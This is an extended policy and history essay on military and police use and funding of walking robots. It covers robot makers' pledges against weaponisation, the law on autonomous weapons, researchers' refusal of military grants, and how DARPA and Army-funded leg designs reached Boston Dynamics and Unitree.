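Critics can object that an unarmed robot may still take part in violence. Suppose police send a robot dog into a flat where they think a man is hiding. It finds him in the back bedroom, so the officers who go in with guns drawn know which door to aim at. On this view, the robot takes part in the raid as an unarmed lookout takes part in a robbery, and its maker shares some responsibility for what follows.

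In 2022, Gizmodo asked Boston Dynamics whether its work with police contradicted its promises about harm and weapons. A spokesperson pointed to the company's statement that it is committed to working with police and the military to keep people safe. The question has become more pressing since US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decided to buy the company's Spot robots. An ICE spokesperson told NHPR that the robot would show officers what was happening in "hazardous, confined, or tactically uncertain environments".

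The spokesperson went on to give the best reply, that officers who can see inside may be able to resolve an incident without immediately sending anyone in. Officers who can see that the man is holding a phone have less reason to shoot him. The same objection could also be made against radios, floor plans and torches, which help armed officers too, and hardly anyone thinks their makers should refuse to sell them to the police.

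Like a lookout, the maker of a scouting robot does wrong only if the raid itself is wrong, and helping with a lawful and necessary arrest is not wrong. So the objection doesn't rule out all sales of scouts to the police, but it does mean that keeping the robot unarmed is not a complete defence. The maker also has to ask who the buyer is and what the buyer does. Boston Dynamics accepts this up to a point, since it rules out customers who would violate privacy and civil rights laws. People who distrust a particular agency will reply that it may act brutally within the law, or that the robots may stay in use for years before a court finds its conduct illegal.

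As with Pathak's choice between a bomb and a team of robots, much depends on what would happen without the robot. It probably makes a raid safer if the police would otherwise have entered without knowing what was inside, but it may lead to a raid if they would have waited outside and negotiated. The same unarmed robot can therefore reduce violence in one city and increase it in another. A published use policy could help if it said when officers may send the robot into a home, but Boston Dynamics does not require buyers to address that.

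### Makers that refuse defence work altogether

A company can avoid these questions by turning away military customers. Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, promised this early on in its *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI*, where its founder, Brett Adcock, wrote, "We will not place humanoids in military or defense applications." He also ruled out any role that requires harming people. The military ban goes well beyond the 2022 letter, because it would exclude even an unarmed robot checking rivets at an air base. Adcock didn't mention police, who could presumably still buy a Figure robot for work that harms nobody.

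The promise was still on Figure's website in June 2025, and there is no public sign that the company has withdrawn it. But Figure has not recently repeated it, and the statement of values on its website in July 2026 does not mention military work. The evidence that the promise still holds comes from outsiders. *Foundation's Defense-driven Data Flywheel*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, described Figure in 2026 as having "explicitly excluded defense applications". Sankaet Pathak of Foundation has said that Figure "has sworn off doing anything in defense", but he runs a competitor that benefits if customers believe it.

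Refusals like Figure's are easy to confuse with the more common promise not to arm robots. Foundation's *Master Plan* contrasts the company with "most humanoid companies in the U.S. that have committed to non-weaponization" but names none of them. A company that has made that commitment can still sell to the Pentagon, as Agility does.

Sacra argues that Figure's absence from the defence market leaves Foundation with less competition for military customers, whose money and field data can then improve the robots it sells to factories. If that is right, a company that turns down military work may end up with worse civilian robots than a rival that accepts it. A company that refuses only to arm its robots gives up less for now, because armies are also buying the kind of work that Digit will do in Georgia. Sacra's *Foundation's Dual-Use Humanoid Strategy* describes Foundation's own first defence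 jobs as maintenance and logistics, so Agility, which signed the letter, and Foundation, which rejects its premise, are selling the US military much the same thing. Agility has promised to refuse if the customer asks for a weapon, and Foundation has not.

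## The case for binding limits and full disclosure

A company that promises not to arm its robots can change its mind, and its promise doesn't bind its owner. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, responded within days of the 2022 open letter. Its *Robotics industry takes a stand* welcomed the pledge as progress but drew attention to Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics. Another Hyundai company, Hyundai Rotem, was developing a "multi-legged walking defense robot" that would carry weapons on counter-terrorism missions, and had also based a different military robot on Spot.

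Governments can drop their own limits too. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently dropped a rule requiring operators of autonomous weapons to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Reuters investigation in Asharq Al-Awsat still described such a requirement as US policy later that year, so the memo's effect is unclear. But the Pentagon wrote the rule itself and can remove it without a vote in Congress.

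Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and restricts other autonomous weapons. UN talks have not yet produced one. In an August 2026 appeal, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line" that the world was close to crossing, Al-Monitor reports. Civil-liberties groups want agencies to disclose what their robots do, and a few roboticists refuse all military funding.

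### Surrender and civilian status

A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon does not choose a particular person to shoot, as a soldier firing a rifle does. The weapon strikes whatever later matches its target profile, a stored description such as a shape, a heat pattern or a speed. The laws of war require the commander to judge whether each attack is lawful, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that commanders cannot hand that judgement to a machine. So the commander has to judge every strike the weapon might make when switching it on.

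That may be possible for a weapon that hunts warships, because a warship is a lawful target by its nature. It is much harder with people:

- A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands gains protection within seconds. To a sensor, the movement may resemble that of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon.
- States do not agree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.
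- A civilian who steals weapons from a base may be a lawful target if they are for the enemy, but not if the theft is for personal gain. The two thefts may look identical.

Wounded soldiers raise the same difficulty. Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, asked how a weapon would spare them "when there is no one there to recognize" their injuries. A swarm that could not recognise surrender might kill everyone it met, which could break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Military planners do not always address these questions. The researchers in the Chinese study of robots clearing a building did not specify rules of engagement or how the robots would treat civilians.

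Human soldiers also misjudge surrender, and the ICRC concedes that people already find such decisions complex. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard law clinic, concedes that soldiers and police sometimes violate rights "egregiously", but argues that people can also respect rights, and can understand and face the consequences when they don't. This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't address whether machines would wrongly kill fewer people. If a machine killed fewer surrendering soldiers than frightened infantry do, the soldiers it spared would have reason to prefer it. Human Rights Watch doubts that software will ever read people as well as people do, but that is a forecast about a technology that is improving quickly.

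The ICRC's point about judging in advance applies even to a very accurate weapon, because the commander still doesn't know whom it will attack. Defenders of autonomy can answer that an officer who orders a platoon to clear a building doesn't know whom the platoon will shoot either. But each soldier in the platoon has to judge the person in front of them, and a court can try that soldier for getting it wrong.

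### Who answers for a wrongful killing

In Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Can Kill, It's Unclear Who Will Be To Blame* (2014), Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the example of a drone that matches faces against a kill list and kills the wrong person. The programmer, the manufacturer and the commander could each blame the others.

Human Rights Watch argues that everyone involved in building and using an autonomous weapon might escape legal responsibility for the harm it does. Prosecutors would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable act of a machine that the operator could not understand, and victims' relatives would face legal obstacles to suing its makers. States have a duty to prosecute serious violations and compensate victims, so using a weapon that makes this impossible in practice would violate the victims' rights again.

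An army could close this gap on paper with a rule that whoever switches the weapon on answers for everything it does. The ICRC's view that the decision to attack always belongs to a human lends some support to such a rule. But courts would hesitate to convict an officer for something nobody could have foreseen, and officers might refuse to use the weapon under such a rule. The rule would be fair only where the officer could foresee what the weapon would do. The ICRC's proposed limits would help with this by restricting the weapon to targets that are military by nature, in a small area without civilians, for a short time, and under a human supervisor able to switch it off.

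None of this is an argument against the kind of armed humanoid Sankaet Pathak of Foundation proposes, whose operator picks each target. The operator would be accountable for the killing, as a soldier with a rifle would.

### What military money does to research

Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist, did civilian service in the 1970s as a conscientious objector. He then studied cognitive maps, the mental pictures people use to find their way around. He told The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War* that the only agency interested in funding this work "wanted to build smart cruise missiles". He moved to artificial intelligence in medicine, and later explained his refusal in an essay called *Why don't I take military funding?*

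Kuipers thinks much military research is "valuable and virtuous", but he worries about what happens over successive grants. A researcher begins with a project that is completely fine. At renewal, the programme officer asks for the same work with a military example in the proposal. At the next renewal there is less money for pure research, but the officer can still support the laboratory if it takes on some military applications. Later the researcher has to visit commanders and persuade them that the work will help in the field. Students depend on the money throughout, so it is hard to stop at any step. After a decade or two, Kuipers says, "you have become a different person".

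A researcher could avoid this by accepting only harmless grants, but Kuipers also wants his refusal to influence others. He told Trinity News that it is "a testimony", which has to be "clear and visible to be useful".

Kuipers was describing colleagues he had watched. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, looked for the same pressure in 7,187 Pentagon grant documents from 2007 to 2023. One call offered fellowships for "blue sky" research with no particular application in mind, but required that the work relate to long-term national security needs and listed training students for the defence workforce among its aims. The documents show what the Pentagon hoped to fund but not how researchers' work changed. Widder and colleagues also found that scientists' promises, in turn, shape what the Pentagon asks for.

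Their most telling example for walking robots is Crusher, a wheeled autonomous tactical vehicle from Carnegie Mellon. The university received 42 per cent of its research funding from the defence department in 2023, by its own figures. In a debate there about the ethics of this money, its computer scientists distinguished weapons research from other work, and counted Crusher as "non-weapons" research because the university had not put a weapon on it. The six companies made a similar distinction in their 2022 letter.

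The University of Michigan, where Kuipers now works, plans to share a computing facility with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. In *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, Rohde (2026) expects the facility to draw researchers and students away from non-military questions.

Many scientists who dislike this pressure still take the money. Steven Aftergood, then at the Federation of American Scientists, told The Village Voice that in many fields "there's no alternative". The physicist Peter Zimmerman opposed President Reagan's missile defence programme but advised friends to take its grants and "do some useful physics". A US Navy official cited chemical detectors and artificial blood as plainly defensive research. Bryson (2016) gives a more principled defence in *Why I took military funding*, arguing that a community must secure its own continuation to be a community.

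Steve Potter, a neuroscientist who built robots controlled by living rat neurons and refused military money, kept a note on his bulletin board that answers Zimmerman. According to the note, scientists who take military funds are cheating if they know their work will be useless to the military, and share responsibility for the outcome if they know it will be useful. But most people doing basic work on how a robot balances probably don't know whether the military will find it useful, and the note doesn't address their situation. It also doesn't help a young scientist with no other funder. *Quantum scientists for disarmament* (2026) acknowledges that many researchers have very limited options, and invites colleagues with military grants to join the debate.

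After Japan's defence ministry began funding university projects in 2015, the country's national science council reaffirmed its commitment not to do military research, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025). The council also asked for more money for civilian research in which scientists work autonomously and publish freely. If one researcher refuses a military grant, it may just go to someone else, but more civilian money would give everyone in the field a real choice.

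### From armies to police

Campaigners also worry that machines developed with military money will be used on the public at home. The Hyundai Rotem robot was already meant for counter-terrorism. Human Rights Watch wants the treaty to cover policing as well as war, while the ICRC's paper does not address policing. People who face an armed robot may not know how to behave, and the robot may wrongly classify their fear as a threat. The prospect of such machines at a protest could also keep people away.

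Both arguments concern machines that decide for themselves when to use force. The Spot robots that ICE plans to buy are unarmed, and an ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that the robots would not replace officers' judgement (*ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*), so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover them.

Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop why he puts little trust in the maker's rules either. If agents used robot dogs to corral migrants, the checks at that moment would be the agent holding the controller and how the government had set up its network. Lawsuits and public pressure could come only afterwards. Boston Dynamics' right to disable a misused robot would not help the people the robot was cornering. Domestic law could at least set out in advance what the agent may not do. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic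 Privacy Information Center asked for "real transparency" about how the machines will work.

### Consent

The demand for disclosure goes further than making abuses easier to catch. Campaigners can argue that hiding a robot's uses wrongs the public in itself:

1. People are entitled to a say in whether the state uses a technology on them, or spends their money or their data on developing it.
2. That say means little if they don't know the facts that could reasonably change their minds.
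3. For walking robots, military and police uses are facts of this kind.
4. Makers, funders and agencies know of such uses and leave them out when they present the robots to the public.
5. So the public has accepted the robots without informed consent, and the people who left the uses out have wronged it, even if no robot ever hurts anyone.

The first premise is more plausible if it is about collective decisions by voters, councils and legislatures. It can't require every person to agree, because police buy radios without asking every resident, and enemy soldiers never consent to the weapons used on them. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* extends the premise to data, warning that anyone's personal data could help train a lethal system and "most of us would never know".

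The objections to Spot in New York's public housing support the third premise.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it requires an actual use or plan that the presenter knows about. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots that was inspired by the Fukushima nuclear accident, shows how hard this can be to establish. Roll Call's *Military Robotics Competition Raises Questions on War Applications* (2015) reports that DARPA spent nearly $100 million on the effort and that its organisers said the robots were for humanitarian purposes, not war. *Should a robot decide when to kill?* (Payne, 2014) quotes Mark Gubrud, a critic who attended, as saying that DARPA was "trying to put a face on it" and really wanted robots to replace soldiers in urban combat. Nourbakhsh observed that a robot able to use a jackhammer could also handle an assault rifle.

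Nourbakhsh described a possible use. Almost any capable machine could be used for harm, so not mentioning that possibility is not concealment. Gubrud described an intended use, and leaving that out would be serious, but he inferred the intention from who was paying. The audience could infer the same, because DARPA's name was on the contest. To show that the organisers misled the public, a critic would need evidence that they knew of military plans for these robots and kept them quiet.

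Armies have good reasons for some secrecy. Disclosure rules can allow for that by covering only who paid for a robot, who bought it and for what kind of task, not tactics or patrol routes. Universities could easily meet this standard, but Inside Higher Ed reports that many announce defence money with pride and "no mention of potential for harm". Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told the publication it is simplistic to see the defence department as focused on "the war machine". Even if she is right, a student choosing a laboratory would want to know about the weapons research as well as the rest.

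Consent requires more than disclosure. Foundation has been open about arming its robots, but that openness gives the people they might be used against no more power to refuse. If the first premise is right, some public body also needs the power to say no.

### Limiting the weapon and leaving the robot alone

A country that accepts these limits may lose an advantage to one that doesn't. The ICRC admits that military powers' reluctance to give up weapons before their rivals has kept landmines in use and held back nuclear disarmament. It therefore urges states to act early. In 1868 some states renounced certain exploding bullets, and in 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people. Armies had not yet used either weapon in battle, so no country had to give up something it relied on. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but most did not ban anti-personnel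 mines until 1997, after mines had done great harm.

Armed humanoids are still at an early stage, but autonomous targeting is further along, and drones in Ukraine already use it. States also give up weapons more readily when they expect little from them, and armies expect a great deal from autonomy. The treaty the ICRC proposes would still let a machine fire by itself at missiles or tanks, so states would give up less by accepting it. But if jamming cuts the link to an armed robot facing infantry, a side that obeys the treaty has to stop firing the robot's weapon, while an opponent that ignores the treaty can let its own robots keep shooting.

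Another objection is that nobody could enforce a ban on machines with so many civilian uses. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, point out that any motivated person or group can build a mobile weapon from free software and off-the-shelf parts. ROS, the free robot software that Open Robotics maintained, now has a military offshoot. Robotics has no specific rules on dual-use research, unlike nuclear and biological work. Righetti and Boulanin think closing off research indiscriminately would do great damage. They instead propose training, risk assessments, some limits on publishing high-risk material and agreed red lines.

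The treaty's supporters avoid much of this problem by regulating what a weapon does rather than what the robot looks like. Under the ICRC's definition, even a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, because no person chooses its victim. Human Rights Watch wants the main duty to cover the use of force in general, so that it also applies to future machines. A robot dog that climbs stairs by itself would stay legal, and so would one that fires a gun under proper human control, but software could not choose a person for it to shoot. Similarly, states that gave up anti-personnel mines could keep anti-vehicle mines, and the ban on blinding lasers left armies free to use lasers against equipment.

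This protects civilian robot makers but makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors can tell from a mine's trigger what sets it off, whereas a software update could let a remotely operated robot start choosing targets overnight. The ICRC wants states to repeat their legal reviews whenever a weapon's targeting changes, but each state would be reviewing its own weapons. After a killing, investigators would often have to work out whether a person or a program had chosen the victim, and the body would not show which. Any such limit would therefore depend on armies recording who approved each shot and letting outsiders see the records.

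## Whether military money can be kept apart from civilian robots

Benjamin Kuipers turns down military grants, and Figure has ruled out military jobs for its humanoids. A researcher or a company can stick to such a choice, but designs are much harder to separate from military money, because engineers publish them, take them to new employers and copy them from products on sale. Military money helped fund two lines of American research. One led from BigDog to the robots Boston Dynamics sells today, and the other led to the small electric robot dogs that Unitree sells by the thousand.

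### From pack mule to factory worker

Marc Raibert began building one-legged hopping robots at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 and founded Boston Dynamics in 1992. He told Scientific American, in *Robot Pack Mule to Carry Loads for G.I.s on the Move*, that his university laboratory made progress without worrying about "a system that could operate out in the real world". DARPA paid him to build such a system, BigDog. Work began in 2002 or 2003, and by 2008 the agency had put $24 million into it, according to Scientific American's *Leggy "BigDog" Robot Set to Step Up for the Military*.

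BigDog weighed 75 kilograms. A petrol engine drove a pump that pressurised fluid to move the legs. The robot placed each foot without using vision to check the ground, compared its position with the intended one, and immediately corrected the difference. In trials it carried half its own weight up difficult hiking trails and could walk 19 kilometres without refuelling.

DARPA and the Marine Corps then ordered a larger successor, the Legged Squad Support System or LS3. The contract gave Boston Dynamics $32 million and 30 months to deliver two prototypes that could each carry 400 pounds (181 kilograms) for 20 miles (32 kilometres). The robots had to follow troops without a driver and make no more than 70 decibels of noise. A second contract in 2013, worth almost $10 million, included a quieter version. *Robot to Serve as Future Military's 'Pack Mule'* (Cronk, 2012) gives the cost of the whole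 five-year programme as $54 million.

Marines took LS3 on patrols during a large Pacific exercise in the summer of 2014, and the trials went badly enough to end the project. *Marine Corps Shelves Futuristic Robo-Mule Due to Noise Concerns* (Seck, 2015) compares the engine to a lawnmower and quotes a spokesman for the Marines' experimental unit, who said the troops saw "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". The Marines were also unsure how to repair such a heavy machine or fit it into a patrol.

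The team spent the last of the second contract's money on Spot, an electric robot the size of a large dog. Spot was quiet, but it could carry only about 40 pounds, and a person had to steer it constantly. By the end of 2015 both robots were in storage. Boston Dynamics later reused the name for the robot dog it now sells to factories and police forces, so a product that the company forbids its customers to arm has a military prototype in its history.

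Atlas began in a similar way. DARPA funded PETMAN, an earlier two-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and BuzzFeed News' *Google Joins The Military-Industrial Complex* describes Atlas as its successor. The company agreed to supply Atlas robots for the DARPA Robotics Challenge under a $10.8 million contract, according to ITPro's *Google acquires veteran robotics firm Boston Dynamics*. Military research money therefore paid for robots in a disaster-relief contest, and the company now uses the Atlas name for a factory robot.

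### What changed when Google bought the company

Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013. It promised to honour the company's military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor itself. CIO's *Under Google, robot maker reduces dependence on military funding* (2014) compared federal records from before and after the sale. Boston Dynamics received $27.8 million from the government in 2011, $33.2 million in 2012 and $31.2 million in 2013. In the eight months or so after the purchase, Boston Dynamics received a single payment of $1.1 million for its part in the DARPA contest, about 5 per cent of the 2013 rate.

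The records cover only unclassified projects, and Google declined to discuss the change, but other decisions are consistent with it. *Army Robotics Researchers Look Far into the Future* (2014) reports that Boston Dynamics left an Army research alliance it had helped to start. Schaft, a Japanese humanoid maker that Google had also bought, stopped taking military money and paid for its own work.

So a company can give up most of its military income within a year if its owner has enough money. Few laboratories have an owner like Google, so most would need the kind of civilian funding that Japan's science council asked for. Even Google did not end the military work immediately. The LS3 patrols took place about seven months after it bought Boston Dynamics, because the Marines had already paid for them. Boston Dynamics also kept what it had learned from more than ten years of building robots for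 DARPA.

### Why the motors mattered

Boston Dynamics left the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, which the US Army's research laboratory set up in 2009 and funded from 2010 to 2020. AFCEA's *Army Taps Industry and Academia to Advance Robotics* puts the alliance's initial budget at $63.2 million, with a possible extension of another $66.5 million. The first members included General Dynamics, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pennsylvania. MIT was a member by the end, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances robotics research* (2019).

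The Army wanted robots that could work as members of a squad. Jonathan Bornstein, who managed the alliance, said, for example, that soldiers surrounding and searching a building could send a robot to watch the back door and report who came out. He called the work basic and applied research, aimed at "the system after the next system". Most of the topics he listed concerned perception, planning and communication, but some of the money went to work on legs, and that work turned out to matter most to the robot dog business.

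An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so engineers usually put gears between the motor and the leg. Legged robots typically had gear ratios between 20:1 and 300:1. A 100:1 gearbox multiplies the motor's turning force by 100, ignoring friction, but it also makes the leg harder for outside forces to move. The motor's resistance to being spun up, as felt at the leg, grows with the square of the gear ratio, so at 100:1 it is 10,000 times as great. When such a leg hits a rock, it barely gives way, and the gear teeth take the shock. Friction in the gears also makes the force of the impact hard to detect at the motor.

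At MIT, Sangbae Kim's laboratory tackled this with DARPA money. The team used large, powerful motors with a single set of low-ratio gears in a robot called the Cheetah. Seok, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Design Principles for Energy-Efficient Legged Locomotion*, measured how much power the 33-kilogram robot used when it trotted at six metres per second. They divided the power by the robot's weight times its speed, a ratio known as the cost of transport:

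973 watts ÷ (33 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 6 m/s) ≈ 0.5

The researchers' figure for the energy a robot uses to move each kilogram a given distance is 15 for BigDog and 2 for ASIMO, Honda's humanoid. By that measure, BigDog used about thirty times as much energy as the Cheetah.

The University of Pennsylvania group went further and removed the gears. Kenneally, De and Koditschek (2016), in *Design Principles for a Family of Direct-Drive Legged Robots*, described Minitaur, a running and leaping robot dog with motors that turned the legs directly. Without gears, a push from the ground reaches the motor almost unchanged, so the robot can sense the ground through its motors and adjust the stiffness of its legs about a thousand times a second. There are also no gears to break. But the motors produce more waste heat, because they have to push hard while turning slowly. To get enough force, the designers made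 the motors about 40 per cent of the robot's mass, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in conventional designs. Kenneally and colleagues credited the Army alliance and a Canadian research council with funding the work.

### A cheap motor and an open design

The Cheetah's motors were custom-made and expensive. Benjamin Katz, a student in Kim's laboratory, replaced them with small motors of the kind sold for drones and remote-controlled aircraft, each with a 6:1 gearbox that raises the resistance at the leg by a factor of only 36. Three identical motor units drove each leg, so anybody could replace a broken one. The robot, called Mini Cheetah, weighed 20 pounds and could do a backflip from standing.

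In *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots*, Katz (2018) hoped his results would "encourage others to employ similar actuation architectures" and included an appendix for code and design files. The laboratory used the motors in Little Hermes, a small two-legged robot, as well as in robot dogs. MIT News' *Mini cheetah is the first four-legged robot to do a backflip* reports that the team was building about ten more Mini Cheetahs to lend to other research groups.

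The Mini Cheetah's funding is harder to trace than that of its predecessors. *Highly Dynamic Quadruped Locomotion via Whole-Body Impulse Control and Model Predictive Control* (2019), which came out of the MIT work, credits the civilian National Science Foundation, the Air Force's research office and Naver Labs, part of a South Korean internet company. *Real-time Optimal Landing Control of the MIT Mini Cheetah* (2021) credits Naver Labs and a joint programme between MIT and SUSTech, a Chinese university, but no military funder. Naver Labs also manufactured the robot, according to KAIST Railab's *Mini Cheetah*. Military money clearly paid for the steps that led to the Mini Cheetah, but these credits are too mixed to call it an Army robot.

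### What Unitree copied and what it built

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in 2016. In his master's thesis at Shanghai University that year, he called MIT's work on earlier versions of the Cheetah "pioneering" and cited the Pennsylvania paper that the Army had helped to fund. Martina, who reviewed the thesis for Reuters, found that Wang listed "defense, security, family and education" as possible uses for his results. Unitree now describes its robots as civilian. The list shows that Wang had thought of military customers from the start, though not that he planned to sell to them.

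Three engineers from the American projects told Martina what they believe Unitree took:

- Katz said that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were "to the millimeter" almost identical to Mini Cheetah's.
- Joao Ramos, who worked in the same MIT laboratory, said that Unitree had copied the robot's shape, structure and design. He gave the company full credit for the "proper engineering" that turned a laboratory machine into a mass-produced one.
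- Gavin Kenneally, from the Pennsylvania group, said the Army-funded project became "basically, the first Unitree robot that had any kind of scale".

Unitree did not respond to Reuters, but it says on its website that it "independently developed the motors, reducers, controllers, and even some sensors" of its robot dogs. This doesn't necessarily contradict Katz and Ramos, because a company can develop its own motors and gearboxes and put them in a copied body. Anyone who owns both robots can check Katz's claim about the dimensions, but checking Unitree's claim would require its design records.

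The witnesses also have something at stake. Katz and Ramos helped create the design, and Kenneally now runs a company that competes with Unitree. But Ramos's praise for Unitree's engineering makes him more credible, and Wang himself acknowledged the MIT work. Reuters found nothing underhanded in what Unitree did, since the American researchers had published their results for others to use.

Other Chinese manufacturers copied Katz's motor unit just as quickly, and he found the copies for sale on AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, within six months of publishing his thesis. He had decided not to manufacture it himself because he thought nobody would buy it. He told Martina that robotics "has advanced a lot because of the availability of actuators", the motor units that move a robot's joints. The cheap copies helped civilian researchers around the world, including in the United States.

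### Two companies and two kinds of robot dog

Kenneally and his colleague Avik De founded Ghost Robotics in 2015, while the Army alliance was still running. Ghost Robotics (2016) launched Minitaur for commercial, rescue and military markets. Its later and larger robot, the Vision 60, sold mostly to military buyers. Kenneally (2023) told Congress that the company had worked closely with early customers on a robot that could meet both government and commercial needs. In *Robots Are Only Useful If They Live Up To Their Potential*, Ghost Robotics reports more than 25 national security customers and says it made its first sale in 2018, to the Army's special operations forces. Martina names a Navy command as the first customer, but in both accounts it was an American special forces unit.

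Ghost Robotics, which sells mainly to armed forces, and Unitree, which calls its products civilian, both drew on the same published research. Martina reports very different prices and sales for the two companies. Unitree's Go2 costs $1,600, while Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 sells for $165,000 or more. Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 Vision 60s in all, while Unitree sold about 18,000 robot dogs in 2025 alone.

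At those prices, 1,000 Vision 60s would bring in more revenue than 18,000 Go2s, at least $165 million compared with $28.8 million. The comparison is rough because Ghost Robotics may have charged less for its early robots and took about eight years to ship 1,000. Unitree's total includes more expensive models, and it may also be too low for a full year, since Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* (2026) reports 17,946 sales in the first nine months of 2025.

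The two robots also do different jobs. The Go2 is a small, cheap machine, while Ghost Robotics builds the Vision 60 for surveillance and searches in harsh conditions. Unitree's B series is a closer match, and the company lists it in the United States for less than $100,000. The Vision 60 costs at least 65 per cent more than that, which is far less than a hundredfold difference. The 18,000 figure covers every model Unitree makes, so it does not measure how far Unitree outsells Ghost Robotics in heavy robot dogs.

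The Go2 could still interest an army, because it comes close to the "cheap and mass" equipment that General Rainey wanted. In September 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver from rules that favour American products so that it could buy two Go2s. The Army stated in its procurement records that American companies did not make enough comparable robots "of a satisfactory quality". Reuters could not establish whether the Army bought them.

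The supply chain also mixes military and civilian robotics. The American company Ghost Robotics switched from Chinese to South Korean motors about two years ago. Its military robots are partly meant to deter China, but Kenneally says that the company still struggles to avoid Chinese magnets and some metal parts. In 2024 the South Korean arms maker LIG bought 60 per cent of the company for $240 million.

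### What this means for the three positions

Supporters of military funding for walking robots can point to results. DARPA paid for BigDog for years before Boston Dynamics had a robot dog to sell. Jaret Riddick, who oversaw the Army alliance's work, told Martina that this work kick-started the American robot dog industry. But DARPA did not get its robot pack mule, and Riddick concedes that without support for large-scale production, Unitree "just kind of consumed that space".

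None of the American researchers who spoke to Reuters wanted the research kept secret. They asked for help in turning it into products. Secrecy would also have deprived the Army of some of the research it was funding, because the Pennsylvania group built on published work from MIT, and MIT then built on Pennsylvania's. The government has mostly relied on trade barriers instead, including a ban on importing future foreign-made models.

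The origin of the money matters less for makers who sell unarmed robots to armies and police. Marines once tested Spot's predecessor, but that does not make Spot any more of a weapon, and Google's purchase is evidence that a company can change its customers and keep its engineers. But a maker's sales contract binds only its own buyers. Boston Dynamics can forbid a customer to put a gun on Spot, but MIT could not attach that condition to a published motor design. A maker's pledge does not bind whoever ends up with the robot either, and both Chinese and American troops have put weapons on Unitree's robots.

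Supporters of binding limits can use the same facts to argue for rules on weapons instead of research. By the time a design is cheap enough to arm in large numbers, its original funder has long since lost control of it. A treaty that bans letting software choose human targets would apply whether a robot's design began with an Army grant or a toy.

This history gives mixed support to the demand for disclosure. Kenneally and colleagues printed the number of their Army agreement on the first page of their paper, so anyone could have traced the link from 2016 onwards, but Reuters reported it only in 2026. People who bought a Go2 had no reason to look. Publishing the source of research money helps historians and journalists, but a city council learns little from it about how a police force plans to use its robot dog.

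### The figures that are missing

Testing the first of the three claims in this debate, that armies fund much of the field, would require budget figures that nobody has compiled. The alliance's $63.2 million covered work on language, perception and armoured vehicles as well as legs, and a breakdown by project would show how much went to walking robots. The test would also need the MIT laboratory's yearly income from each funder, including Naver Labs, and the amount Google and later owners spent on Boston Dynamics, to compare with the roughly $92 million in federal money from 2011 to 2013.

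Unitree's sales figures don't show how much China's military buys. ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* finds that researchers and educational institutions still account for most of the demand for the company's humanoids, though commercial demand is growing fast. A military university could count as an educational institution, so only a list of customers would show the military's purchases. Unitree also receives state subsidies, and state money that isn't labelled military can still pay for a robot that soldiers use.

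Even complete accounts would not show whether somebody else would have paid for BigDog or Minitaur if the US military had not. Honda's ASIMO suggests that a company could pay for a walking humanoid, and the motors that made the Mini Cheetah cheap came from the market for drones and model aircraft. But Katz thought his design had no market, though the whole field soon wanted it. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing laboratories that took military money with similar ones that didn't, and counting how many of each group's ideas ended up in robots on sale.

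## What armies are paying for now, and how well it works

The US armed forces are paying for walking robots again, mostly humanoids this time. The sums on public record are far below the $54 million that the LS3 robot mule cost. China's army is trying to buy humanoids and the data to train them. Ukraine is interested in humanoids too, but the robots it sends to the front have wheels or tracks. Much of the public information about these programmes comes from companies looking for investors, so it matters whether a figure comes from a company or from an official record.

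### Foundation and its Phantom robot

Foundation has courted the US military more openly than any other American humanoid maker. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026) reports that the company has $24 million in research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force to study how humanoids might help with logistics, inspection and weapons handling. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* describes a more aggressive purpose, testing robots designed to breach enemy positions. Under either description, the military is paying for research and has not ordered robots for soldiers to use.

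The $24 million figure is doubtful. The contracts were worth $10 million, according to de Boer in *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots*. Focal News could trace only $3.22 million in federal spending records, which leaves nearly $21 million unexplained. The gap may be innocent. A company may quote a contract's ceiling, the most the government could spend under it, while the records show only what agencies have committed so far. Robotics Press' *Phantom (Humanoid Combat Robot)* lists an SBIR Phase III award among the contracts, and such awards have no upper limit, so a small payment today could come with a large potential value. Foundation could settle the question by publishing its contract numbers, but $3.22 million is the safer figure until it does.

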